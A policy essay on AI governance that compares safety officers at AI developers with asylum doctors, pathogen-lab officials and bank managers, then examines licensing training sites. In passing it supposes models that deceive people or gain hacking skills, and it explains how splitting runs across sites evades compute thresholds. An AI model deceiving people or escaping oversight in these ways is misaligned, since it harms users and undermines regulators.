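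This is a good reason to combine a strong resident doctor with outside inspection. The Commissioners could question patients away from the superintendent and compare the case-book with what they saw. The wider record shows that their visits were infrequent and often shallow, but a superintendent who expected a visit had some reason to keep honest records.

### One doctor and five hundred patients

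Another problem was that county asylums kept growing. John Arlidge, a doctor and former medical superintendent at St Luke's, described the effects in *On the State of Lunacy and the Legal Provision for the Insane* (1859). A superintendent might have to walk through more than a mile of wards and offices each day, with four or five hundred patients in them. He would ask the attendant in each ward whether there was anything to report, glance round, say good morning to a few people and move on. Spending one minute with each of 450 patients would take him seven and a half hours.

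In practice, the attendants observed the patients. Most had no training and spent much of the day cleaning, making beds and serving meals. A patient with severe melancholy might not mention a pain, and an attendant might not recognise the first signs of pneumonia. Arlidge says that by the time somebody told the doctor, there might be little he could do except sign a convincing death certificate. He was sure that some deaths in large asylums had been avoidable, though he gives no count.

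The Commissioners agreed with him about size. In a report of 1857, which Arlidge quotes, they warned that in a very large asylum no doctor could know the patients individually, and "the physician as well as the patient loses his individuality". They opposed the enlargement of Hanwell and Colney Hatch, two huge asylums near London. The Middlesex magistrates wanted the enlargement because they thought one big asylum would be cheaper than two smaller ones, and they persuaded the Home Secretary. The Commissioners' own figures suggested that the largest asylums cost more per patient.

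Arlidge also thought that size prevented cures. He contrasted recovery rates of 20 or 30 per cent in large asylums with 60 per cent or more under better arrangements. This comparison is weak because the big county asylums took many old and chronic patients whom a hospital like Bethlem would have refused. His argument about attention is much stronger. If a law requires a doctor to live in an asylum but does not limit the number of patients, the doctor may know hardly any of them.

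### Whether the rule mainly helped doctors

Doctors had much to gain from a law that required institutions to employ them. In *They too easily believe what they hear*, a thesis on public attitudes to Victorian asylums, Rae (2014) refers to the "legally imposed monopoly" that the profession gained in 1845. Women had owned many private asylums before then, and Rae argues that the change pushed them out of ownership and towards charity work. In a broader and better-known critique from the 1970s, the sociologist Andrew Scull argued that doctors had won control of the insane without showing that they could cure them better than laymen could.

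The hospital rule can explain only part of such a monopoly, because it covered few institutions. But the profession's interest was plain. When Bethlem advertised its new post, the journal *Bethlem Hospital* expressed "unqualified and unbounded satisfaction" with the salary, which it saw as recognition of what medical services were worth. It then argued that the hospital needed three more doctors. Arlidge, who wanted larger medical staffs and better pay for superintendents, was also a doctor.

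They could be right despite their self-interest, since Wood clearly had more work than one person could do. A better argument against the rule is that humane care did not always depend on doctors. William Tuke, a Quaker tea merchant, founded the York Retreat in the 1790s. It became famous for treating patients kindly under mostly lay management, in the same period that Bethlem's physician approved the iron frame for Norris. Treating pneumonia required medical training, but anyone who saw a patient lying naked on straw, thought it was wrong and had the authority to order a nightgown could help.

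The profession also asked the public to trust doctors a great deal. Rae describes an 1880 exchange in which W. G. Balfour, an asylum doctor, admitted that the law could allow a private asylum to confine a sane person, but thought this seldom happened because doctors were honest. Many no doubt were, but a patient with a dishonest doctor would have needed some other protection.

### What modern trials show about presence

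Modern intensive care provides a better test than Victorian hospitals, because no Victorian regulator gave some hospitals a resident doctor and left similar ones without one. In 2013 Meeta Kerlin and colleagues published a year-long randomised trial at a teaching hospital in Philadelphia. In randomly chosen blocks of seven nights, a senior intensive-care specialist stayed in the unit overnight. In the other blocks, junior doctors looked after the patients and could telephone a specialist at home.

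Having a specialist on site at night made no clear difference. Among 1,598 patients, those admitted on nights with a specialist on site left the unit about as quickly as the others. Their risk of dying there was 7 per cent higher, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 10 per cent lower to 28 per cent higher, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

The trial tested adding a more senior expert to a unit that already had competent staff, since junior doctors were there every night and specialists ran the unit by day. It did not test having no doctor at all, so it is weaker evidence about places like Bethlem's basement, which had only nurses at night. A leading AI developer is closer to the unit's position than to Bethlem's, because it employs hundreds of people who understand its models. One more expert might add little there, unless that person had some authority or independence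 that the others lacked.

A larger but less rigorous study, published by David Wallace and colleagues in 2012, supports this reading. They compared deaths among 65,752 patients in 49 American intensive care units. In units where daytime doctors did not have to involve a specialist, having one on site at night was associated with 38 per cent lower odds of death. If 15 in every 100 patients would otherwise have died, odds that much lower would mean about 10 deaths. There was no benefit in units where specialists already managed or reviewed every patient by day. However, the hospitals chose their own staffing, so those that paid for night specialists may have been better in other ways. A 2017 review for the American Thoracic Society, also led by Kerlin, did not find that night specialists reduced deaths overall.

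Nursing homes resemble asylums more closely, because people live in them for years and depend on poorly paid attendants. US federal rules require each home that takes Medicare or Medicaid money to have a doctor as medical director. The director is responsible for carrying out the home's care policies and coordinating medical care, but does not have to live there or work full time. Because all these homes must have a director, researchers cannot easily compare homes with and without one.

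In 2009, Frederick Rowland and colleagues compared 547 homes whose directors held a professional certificate in the job with about 15,000 other homes, using the faults that government inspectors had recorded. On a scale where an average home scores 1 and a perfect one scores 0, the homes with certified directors averaged 0.90 and the rest 1.00. After the researchers allowed for other differences between the homes, certification accounted for an improvement of up to 15 per cent.

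Well-run homes may be more likely to hire certified directors, or to encourage their existing directors to get the certificate. The directors' professional association also promoted the certificate and published the study in its journal, so the evidence for the profession's value again came from the profession itself. The study measured training rather than time on site, so a certified director who visited for an hour a week would have counted the same as one who was there every night.

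## Who could be the responsible professional at an AI developer

No leading AI developer seems to have a safety officer whose position is as strong as the one the Commissioners in Lunacy wanted for Bethlem's resident physician. Some have a senior person in charge of safety, but that person needs no recognised qualification, reports only to others in the company and would probably face no personal penalty for neglecting the job. Governments have created stronger posts at dangerous laboratories, fertility clinics and banks. These suggest that a similar post at AI developers is possible, but that it could fail if lawmakers held someone responsible for accidents without giving that person the power to prevent them.

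### Five parts of the job

A law that puts a doctor in an asylum can protect patients in up to five ways:

- Qualification: the doctor has training or experience that people outside the asylum recognise.
- Presence: the doctor works where the danger is and can see it directly.
- Authority: the doctor can give staff orders, including an order to stop.
- Personal liability: the doctor can lose money, a career or even liberty for neglecting the job.
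- Outside duty: the doctor must tell somebody other than the employer when something goes wrong.

Liability, authority and a duty to someone outside the developer are each much weaker alone. A safety officer who is liable but has no authority is punished for other people's decisions. If the officer has authority but no outside duty, they can stop a dangerous training run, but they can also hide one.

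At an AI developer, the closest equivalent to walking round the wards would be reading test results and monitoring alerts as they arrive, without having to ask a manager for access. Somebody standing beside the chips would learn very little, and the chips may be in a data centre that the researchers never visit.

### The official at a pathogen laboratory

American laboratories that hold anthrax, Ebola virus and other especially dangerous pathogens must register with the government and name a Responsible Official. The rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, require the official to be physically present at the laboratory, not just available by telephone or video, and able to respond quickly to an accident. They do not require the official to live there.

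The official must also have authority to act for the laboratory, and must make sure that somebody inspects, at least once a year, every room where staff store or use the pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* adds that the job involves dealing with senior management as well as scientists and contractors. The rules do not expressly let the official halt an experiment, though it would be hard to ensure compliance without that power.

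The rules are much less demanding about expertise. The official needs to know the regulations and pass a security check for things like serious crimes and links to terrorism. The rules don't list a scientific degree as a requirement, so a lawyer who had never worked in a laboratory could apparently qualify.

Suppose a laboratory uses a chemical to kill a pathogen before sending samples elsewhere, but some of the pathogen survives. If the official cannot work out why, they must immediately report the failure to one of the two federal agencies that run the scheme. They must also make sure staff know how to report safety concerns anonymously to government hotlines. Federal law allows fines against individuals as well as institutions for breaking these rules.

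The provision on vacancies may be the most useful one for AI. A laboratory that loses its official must tell the government at once, and can keep using the pathogens only if it appoints a replacement who has passed the security check. It can name deputies in advance, so a well-prepared laboratory might hardly pause its work.

It is hard to know how much safer these officials make laboratories, because every registered laboratory must have one and there are none without one to compare. They don't prevent every serious failure. In 2015 the US Army found that its Dugway laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for over a decade while staff believed it was dead. An official on site could have seen the samples every day without noticing, because the fault was in the method for killing the anthrax and in the tests meant to confirm that it was dead. An AI safety officer would face the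 same difficulty if a developer's tests failed to detect a dangerous ability.

### The person responsible at a fertility clinic

British fertility clinics have stricter rules about qualifications. Every licence names a "person responsible", who supervises the clinic's licensed work. At a clinic that treats patients, this person normally needs two years of relevant practical experience and either a degree-level qualification in medicine or biology or an academic nursing qualification that the regulator accepts. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), must also be satisfied with the person's character.

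The person responsible must ensure that the clinic has suitable staff, equipment and practices, and that the HFEA receives a report on the cause of any serious adverse event. If they fail in these duties, the HFEA can revoke the clinic's licence.

A "person responsible" is criminally liable for less than the title suggests. McNab (2004), then the HFEA's chief executive, told clinics in *Chief Executive's letter* that prosecutors had charged a person responsible after an embryologist at the same clinic kept embryos unlawfully. The person responsible had known nothing about it. The Court of Appeal decided that holding the post did not make someone guilty of a colleague's crime, and that the licence was the proper means of control. This seems fair, but it gives a lazy supervisor little reason to fear prosecution for what they fail to find out.

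The post's main weakness is its lack of authority. In *Modernising fertility law* (2023), the HFEA complains that the law gives the person responsible heavy duties but no formal powers to change anything. This mattered less when the person responsible was often a doctor who owned the clinic. The HFEA's discussion paper *Regulatory reform* (2022) suggests that people in the post may now struggle to make changes at clinics that belong to a larger group or a hospital trust. By 2025, groups owned 49 of the 107 clinics that treated patients, according to the HFEA's *The fertility sector 2024/25* (2025).

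If a clinic needs another embryologist and the group's head office refuses to pay for one, the person responsible still has to answer for the staffing. The HFEA can treat poor staffing as a critical failing if it is bad enough. The law provides for no deputy and does not let the person responsible delegate the job.

HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 25 September 2025* (2025) record the chair of the licensing committee saying that some clinics now struggle to find qualified people for the post. He also treats rapid turnover in the post as a possible sign of turmoil and rule-breaking at a clinic. An AI regulator could easily watch for the same sign. OpenAI's first head of preparedness, who led its work on catastrophic risks, moved to another job in the company after about nine months, and his successor had also left the role by the following spring.

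British fertility treatment is quite safe. Clinics reported 792 incidents in more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation in 2024/25, and the HFEA classed none of them as the most serious kind. But clinics also have licences and regular inspections, so this record isn't due only to the person responsible.

The Homerton Fertility Centre in London shows how closely the protections are connected. The HFEA suspended its licence in March 2024 after three serious incidents and restored it that August, once the clinic had made corrections, according to BioNews' *UK fertility clinics safety improves despite major incident*. A later inspection found nothing that needed improvement, and HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2025) record that the licensing committee was pleased the person responsible was engaging well with inspectors. Having a good person in the post probably helped the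 clinic improve, and so did the five-month suspension.

The HFEA can act against a clinic only through its licence. In *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, the HFEA asks for a power to fine clinics because suspending a licence can interrupt the treatment of patients who have done nothing wrong. An AI regulator that could punish a negligent safety officer only by shutting down the company would have a similar problem.

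### Senior managers at British banks

British banking law relies more on personal liability. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or by saying that decisions were made collectively. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, describes how the regime works in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Regulators approve each senior manager as fit for the particular job. The manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to fulfil them. For example, the finance chief is responsible for the bank's financial resources, and the operations chief for its technology. Each firm also draws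 up a map of who is responsible for what.

A map like this might have helped prevent the mix-up that left Anthropic's hacking tests connected to the internet. If one named manager had been responsible for checking the connection, neither Anthropic nor its contractor could have assumed the other had checked it.

Senior managers also have to be open with regulators. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* discusses a manager who was the only person at his firm with full knowledge of regulatory trouble abroad. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took action against him for failing to disclose it. An AI safety officer with the same duty would have to tell the regulator about a dangerous test result even if the chief executive wanted to keep it private.

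About 95 per cent of the firms that the PRA surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. But the PRA was judging its own policy by asking firms it regulates. Reid notes in *A recent PRA report on SMCR provides feedback on the regime* that the survey covered less than a tenth of those institutions.

The enforcement figures are less impressive. By September 2020, when the regime covered roughly 49,000 firms, the FCA had opened 34 investigations involving senior managers. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* later counted 68 investigations since 2017 and two final notices. FCA figures obtained by the law firm HSF Kramer (2024) show that the FCA had taken action in two senior-manager cases since 2022 and closed 28 without action.

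Firms seldom report their own managers either. According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*, the PRA received 16 reports of misconduct by senior managers over about four and a half years, when around 7,850 people held approved posts. The PRA had also never formally rejected an applicant, though firms can withdraw an application if they expect a refusal.

The numbers could mean that managers behaved well because they feared punishment, or that regulators missed most of the bad behaviour. Either way, they make it hard to claim that the regime has ended many careers unfairly.

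When regulators do act, the fines are moderate. The PRA fined a former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808, partly for failing to take reasonable steps to control the business. JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined* describes this as only the third successful case against a senior manager under the regime's conduct rules.

In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the UK government now aims to halve the regime's burden. Firms would notify regulators of some senior appointments instead of waiting for approval, and Parliament would repeal the statutory duty to certify less senior staff every year. Large firms had complained that this duty required thousands of assessments, and some said the certificate had become a formality. The bill reached the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

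These reforms would keep senior managers' personal duties, so they are a weak argument against having a responsible person at an AI developer, though a better one against extending the same paperwork to hundreds of engineers.

The rules on vacancies would need changing for AI. Under the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), a firm that unexpectedly loses a senior manager has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a successor, and regulators then have up to three months to decide. In that time, a developer could complete about three 58-day training runs with only a stand-in responsible for safety. The PRA now applies the senior managers' conduct rules to stand-ins, which helps. It has also cut its typical decision time from 62 days to 28, which shows that a regulator can approve people fairly quickly.

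### Safety officers at AI companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the nearest thing to a responsible professional at a leading developer. Under the 2025 versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer oversees the policy and decides with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards are good enough for training or release. Staff can anonymously report possible breaches to the officer, who must tell the board about any that create a material risk. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so some details may have changed.

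Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer, held the post in 2025. A chief executive would find it harder to ignore a co-founder than a junior safety manager, and Kaplan understands the models. But he also helped lead the research he was supposed to check. The policy did not require him to report a breach to a government, and the board that could receive his complaints could also change the policy.

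OpenAI's head of preparedness leads its work on testing for catastrophic risks. The company advertised the post in December 2025 with a salary of $555,000 plus shares. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The head of preparedness can therefore warn that a model is too dangerous to release, but cannot stop the release alone.

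Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, plans for dealing with dangerous abilities go to internal councils, including one for the safety of very advanced AI. Committees can catch mistakes that one person would miss, but they make it easier for everyone to assume somebody else will object. The British commission made the same complaint about banks.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, divides the work more carefully. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and it sets out four kinds of responsibility for severe risks that those with the most powerful models should assign. A board committee or similar body oversees how the company manages these risks. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks that their work creates. Another executive, such as a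 chief risk officer, supports and monitors how those risks are managed, and must not also be in charge of research or products. Internal auditors or outside assessors check whether the arrangements are adequate.

The Code's rule about the monitoring executive directly addresses the problem of Kaplan's two jobs, because a chief science officer could be responsible for the risk but somebody else would have to monitor it. Under the Code, developers should also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security.

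The Code neither requires the monitoring executive to have a particular qualification nor makes them personally liable. The company reports to the European AI Office, but the executive has no separate duty to do so. American proposals require even less. The House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would require a developer to describe its "internal governance practices", but it would not create a post.

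| Post | Qualification | Presence | Authority | Personal liability | Outside duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethlem's resident physician, from late 1853 | Doctor | Lived on site | Over all staff | Dismissal or small fines | Reports to the Commissioners |
| Pathogen laboratory official | Security check only | Required | Can act for the laboratory | Fines possible | Reports to federal agencies |
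| Fertility clinic's person responsible | Degree-level, with two years' experience | Supervises, no set hours | No formal powers | Mainly through the clinic's licence | Reports to the HFEA |
| Senior bank manager | Judged individually | Not specified | Depends on the job | Fines and bans | Must be open with regulators |
| Anthropic's officer, 2025 policy | None required | Works in the company | Shares decisions with the chief executive | None in the policy | None, reports to the board |
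| OpenAI's head of preparedness | None required | Works in the company | Advises | None in the framework | None in the framework |
| Monitoring executive in the EU Code | None required | Not specified | Monitors and supports | None in the Code | Only through the company |

### What a safety officer can do before resigning

Two departures in 2026 show how little some safety staff can do when they disagree with their employer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. According to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, but judged current models to be low-risk. This was his personal estimate, not the company's reply.

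By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. Digital Market Reports quoted him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because most of the relevant evidence is inside the company.

Neither man seems to have had the power to stop a model. Their resignations attracted attention, but no law required either company to pause, answer the criticism or explain the departure to a regulator.

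A safety officer can object internally and, at Anthropic, take a serious breach to the board. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they tell the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and update the person who made the report every month.

But this law allows employees to speak without requiring them to. A requirement might be easier on them, because an officer who chooses to call the attorney general looks disloyal, whereas one who must call within three days can tell colleagues they had no choice under the law. The company would also know in advance that the government would learn of a bad result, which gives it a reason to deal with the problem first.

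A resignation would matter much more under the pathogen rule on vacancies, because a developer would have to stop training when its safety officer left and could restart only with an approved replacement. The 50,000 chips in the example run cost $2.4 million a day at $2 an hour each, so a week's pause would waste about $17 million. That would give the chief executive a strong reason not to ignore an officer who might leave.

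This would also give the officer a dangerous amount of leverage, because they could threaten to resign over pay or a political disagreement unrelated to safety. Approved deputies would limit this leverage, as they do in laboratories. But a company could choose deputies who never objected to anything, so the regulator would need to examine them as carefully as the officer. The regulator could also interview every departing officer about why they left.

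### Objections to the post

AI safety is not a licensed profession. No professional body can strike off a careless AI safety officer, and no examination shows that someone can judge whether a model is dangerous. The pathogen and banking rules suggest that a government doesn't need to wait for a profession to develop. It could approve each person based on their experience of testing models or securing computer systems. It should probably avoid a narrow list of degrees, since the HFEA now wants to widen its own list. The officer would still lack the professional colleagues that a doctor can often rely on to back up an unpopular decision.

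There is also no agreed standard of care, so if an AI model helps somebody make a weapon, a court may find it hard to say what a reasonable safety officer would have done. Banking law offers a partial answer. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. It found that he had failed to get enough assurance that the main supplier was ready, and it could decide this without a complete theory of safe software.

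An AI regulator could similarly ask whether the officer checked that the test environment was offline, read the results before approving the release, and followed up a warning from staff. Failing to do these things would be fair grounds for a penalty. It would be much less fair to punish an officer for misjudging an ambiguous test that experts disagreed about, and nobody yet has a good standard for such cases. The law should therefore punish neglect and concealment rather than every bad outcome.

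A third worry is that the board would use the officer as a scapegoat. This could easily happen to someone in a post like that of the "person responsible" at a fertility clinic, who has the duties but may not control the budget. The PRA argues in its evaluation that individual responsibility should add to the board's responsibility and not replace it, and most of the people it consulted agreed. For that to work at an AI developer, the officer would need the power to pause a training run or a release until the board decided. If the directors overruled the officer, they would have to record their reasons and send them to the regulator, and responsibility for the decision would then move to them.

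The work may also be too large for one person. An officer who spent one minute on each of the 141,000 test runs that Anthropic reviewed would need 2,350 hours, or about 294 eight-hour days of doing nothing else. The officer would need a staff, at least one deputy and software to search the records. The HFEA has asked for deputies in fertility clinics for similar reasons, though it wants clear lines of responsibility so that neither person can blame the other.

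Pay creates a further problem that none of these posts fully solves. An officer with $5 million in company shares would lose $100,000 if a delayed launch cut the share price by 2 per cent. By comparison, the Wyelands fine was roughly $150,000, and regulators rarely impose such fines. Even an honest officer might slightly underrate the evidence for delay. A developer could pay its officer entirely in salary, and the law could ban the officer from holding its shares, much as Bethlem's governors banned Charles Hood from treating private patients. But that would make the post less attractive to the people best able to do it, many of whom already own shares in the company they would have to check.

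## Whether the training site is the right thing to license

A safety officer can answer for an institution only if the law has defined its boundaries. An asylum's patients, attendants and dangers were all in one building, so a licence to run the building covered almost everything that could go wrong. An AI developer works across many buildings, often rents them from other companies, and makes a model that can be moved out of all of them within an hour. Licensing the sites would help a regulator find and measure the work, but the company is better suited to hold the main licence.

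### How training spreads beyond one building

The main training run can happen in several places at once. Suppose a developer puts a full copy of the model in each of two data centres. At every step, the computers at each site process half of the training text for that step and work out how the weights should change. The sites exchange their results over a fibre-optic cable, and the software averages them and makes the same change to both copies. The copies therefore stay identical, and the developer ends up with a single model.

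Leading developers already train models across several data centres. OpenAI did so with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), though the distances between the sites are not public. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked a new data centre in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin so that the two can work on the same model. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the distance at roughly 700 miles. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the company had to spread the work because land and power are limited in any one place. The Microsoft article is an advertisement for the new network, and it names no finished model from the two sites.

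Spreading a training run across distant sites need not slow it down much. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the research group Epoch AI plans a hypothetical run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 km of cable. Each training step would take about five seconds, and the sites could exchange results in under a quarter of a second. Even in the worst case, a 100-day run would take five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

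Epoch still expects companies to prefer one large campus if they can get enough electricity for it. Splitting a training run across several sites adds parts that can fail and requires permits in several places. But a law that applied only to very large sites would give developers another reason to split their runs.

Many of these buildings belong to companies other than the one training the AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Even SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, rents computing power to Anthropic and Google. These arrangements can change quickly. Anthropic signed a $45 billion deal with the data-centre company Nscale in August 2026, and DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*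 reported in October that the two were discussing another.

When a developer rents a training site, the site's owner looks after the chips and knows who is paying for them, but the developer decides what to train and how to test it. A regulator could use a site licence to make the owner responsible for locks, staff checks and network connections. It would make little sense to hold the owner responsible for whether the developer's model deceives people.

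Training also continues after the main run. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes training as a range of jobs with different requirements, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the production of artificial training data. Some of these are even easier to spread out than the main run. In reinforcement learning, hundreds of computers can attempt tasks separately and send back their attempts, without exchanging results at every step. A developer could do the main run at a site in Wisconsin, use a second site in Texas to teach the model to write software, and test it at a third in Oregon. If the model became good at hacking during the Texas training, a licence for the Wisconsin site would not cover the place where it gained that ability.

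Finally, a model can be copied and taken off the site. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send it in about 27 minutes. Anyone with the file and enough chips can then run the model or train it further somewhere else, even if the original site is closed. Asylum staff could see an escaped patient's empty bed, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so the theft is harder to notice.

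### One training run at four sites

Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Now suppose the developer divides the chips equally among four sites. Each site has 25,000 chips and does 2.5 × 10^25 operations. If the law requires a licence for any site that does 10^26 operations on a model, none of the four needs one. If the threshold applies instead to all the operations the developer uses to train the model, the run reaches it after 29 days, as it would have done in one building.

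The developer might have split the run because no single site had enough electricity. But another could split a run to avoid the law, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring". They compare thresholds with the work of individual cloud providers and conclude that such splitting would be hard to detect unless the providers shared information. If four landlords owned the four sites, each would see only a quarter of the run.

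A lower threshold would only partly help. If it were 10^25 operations, each of the four sites would need a licence after about 12 days. But a developer with eleven equal sites would stay below that threshold at each one, and Epoch's hypothetical run used 23 sites.

A regulator would do better to measure what a site's chips could do than what they did for one model. In a year, one of these 25,000-chip sites could do about 3 × 10^26 operations, enough for three full frontier runs. A regulator that measured capacity would want to know about the site even if it only did a quarter of each run. The other solution is to treat linked sites as one, as the American chip rule of November 2026 does.

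### Why a regulator would still want to know about sites

There are few large sites, and few companies own them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A regulator could therefore learn a lot by dealing with five companies, although some of their chips are in other countries.

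Sites are also hard to hide. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts to run computing power that Epoch estimates was equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, 100,000 chips need about 110 megawatts, as much as roughly 87,000 American homes. Even one of the four smaller sites would use the same amount of power as about 22,000 homes, which the local electricity company would notice.

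An inspector who counts 25,000 chips at a site can also work out the most computation it could have done in a month, without relying on the developer's account of what it trained. No inspector can check a safety framework in a similar way. Knowing whom to call at each site, and who can switch off the machines, also helps if a run has to stop in an emergency.

However, finding the building does not show that a frontier model is being trained there. If the 100,000 chips in the example were H100s, they would amount to less than 6 per cent of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Epoch thinks about half of OpenAI's computing power that year was used to serve its customers. From outside, a data centre serving customers looks much like one training a frontier model.

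Licensing sites could also become unworkable if training is decentralised. Kryś and colleagues distinguish the multi-site training that big companies do from decentralised training, in which many people contribute computers over the ordinary internet and nobody is fully in charge. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models with about 10 billion weights on computers on different continents. No such project is yet fully independent of a central organiser, but some of the start-ups want to achieve this. If they succeed, a regulator would have neither a large site nor a company to license, and it might be impossible to switch the model off.

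So far these projects are small. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the biggest models of the time. The computing power used in such projects was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch doubts the trends will continue, because volunteers would have to contribute a huge number of chips. The largest volunteer computing project ever, which simulated proteins, could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak speed. That is enough to train a model like GPT-4 but only a fifth of today's usual legal threshold.

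*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade. Epoch's estimate seems better supported for the next few years, since it compares the actual sizes of the projects. But if better methods let somebody build a dangerous model with a hundredth of today's computing power, one of these networks could train it even while well behind the leaders.

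### What a nuclear site licence does

Britain's nuclear site licence is a good working example of licensing a dangerous place. A company needs one before it begins any nuclear work, and IET's *Legal framework of nuclear power* explains that each licence is unique to one site. Before granting a licence, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) must accept the company's safety case, a detailed argument that the installation will be safe. It must also find that the site is suitable and that the applicant can comply with the licence conditions, as ONR's *The Processing of Licence Applications for New Nuclear Sites* sets out. The licence therefore depends partly on a judgement about the organisation, even though it is tied to a site.

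The licence defines the site and what the company may install there. ONR attaches 36 standard conditions, which cover the site from design to decommissioning, and it can add others at any time.

According to *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, by the previous regulator, HSE, most of these conditions require the company to devise and carry out "adequate arrangements" for things such as controlling operations and supervising staff. The company writes its own detailed rules, much as AI developers do. But because the arrangements must be adequate, the regulator can object to weak rules, and breaking a condition is a criminal offence. American AI law has no equivalent of either for safety frameworks.

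The licence also ties the company to the site. A company cannot transfer it to another, so a new operator has to apply for its own. ONR explains that an operator also needs a new licence to extend the site or to add an installation that the old licence does not cover. The assessment can take a few months for a small boundary change, or well over a year if several things change at once.

This system suits nuclear power because the danger is in one place. The fuel in a reactor is heavy and intensely radioactive, and it needs cooling even after the reactor shuts down. If it escapes, people nearby are usually the first to suffer, so it matters a great deal whether the site is next to a city or likely to flood. A thief would have to carry the material away, and an inventory would show that it was missing. Spent fuel and contaminated buildings stay dangerous after the company stops making electricity,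 so the licence has to cover decommissioning.

Little of this is true of a data centre. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the town beside the data centre is in no more danger than a town on another continent. Once the developer moves the weights elsewhere, the building is just a hall of expensive computers. Theft is the one danger that a nuclear-style inspector could usefully work on there, because the weights have to be stored somewhere, and the locks, cables and staff of that place affect how easily they can be stolen.

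Reactors also change slowly. An operator may run the same one for forty years, while the developer in the example could finish twelve training runs in one year in the same buildings. If every new model counted as a new installation, the developer might wait a year for permission to do a month's work. But if new models never counted, the licence would remain valid while the models trained there became much more dangerous.

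ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) lists a power under the standard conditions that could help with this. The regulator can require its consent before a company that already has a licence takes a particular step. An AI regulator could license a developer once, let it do routine work freely, and require consent only before a training run ten times larger than its last one. The regulator would then have to look closely at perhaps one run in several years instead of twelve a year. However, a model can become more dangerous without a larger run.

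Licensing frontier AI developers would at least be similar in scale to licensing nuclear operators. The UK government's *10th CNS UK national report* counts three companies with site licences for Britain's civil nuclear power stations, which have nine operating reactors. There are only a few more frontier developers than that.

### Reporting clusters and controlling chips

The United States briefly had a much lighter rule about sites. The Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), a separate part of the order required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations and disclose how they handled security and risk.

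The order initially defined a large cluster as a set of linked machines in a single data centre that could in theory do 10^20 operations a second. If the chips in the example sustain 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, all 100,000 in one building would just reach that threshold. The 25,000 at each of the developer's four sites would reach only a quarter of it, so the developer would not have had to report any site as a cluster. It would still have had to report a run larger than 10^26 operations, so each duty covered some of what the other missed. Rahman similarly recommends combining laws about models with a register of clusters.

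The chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is stricter, but it has a different purpose. American officials had held since 2009 that renting out computing power did not count as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore use one over the internet in a data centre abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the existing restrictions in this way.

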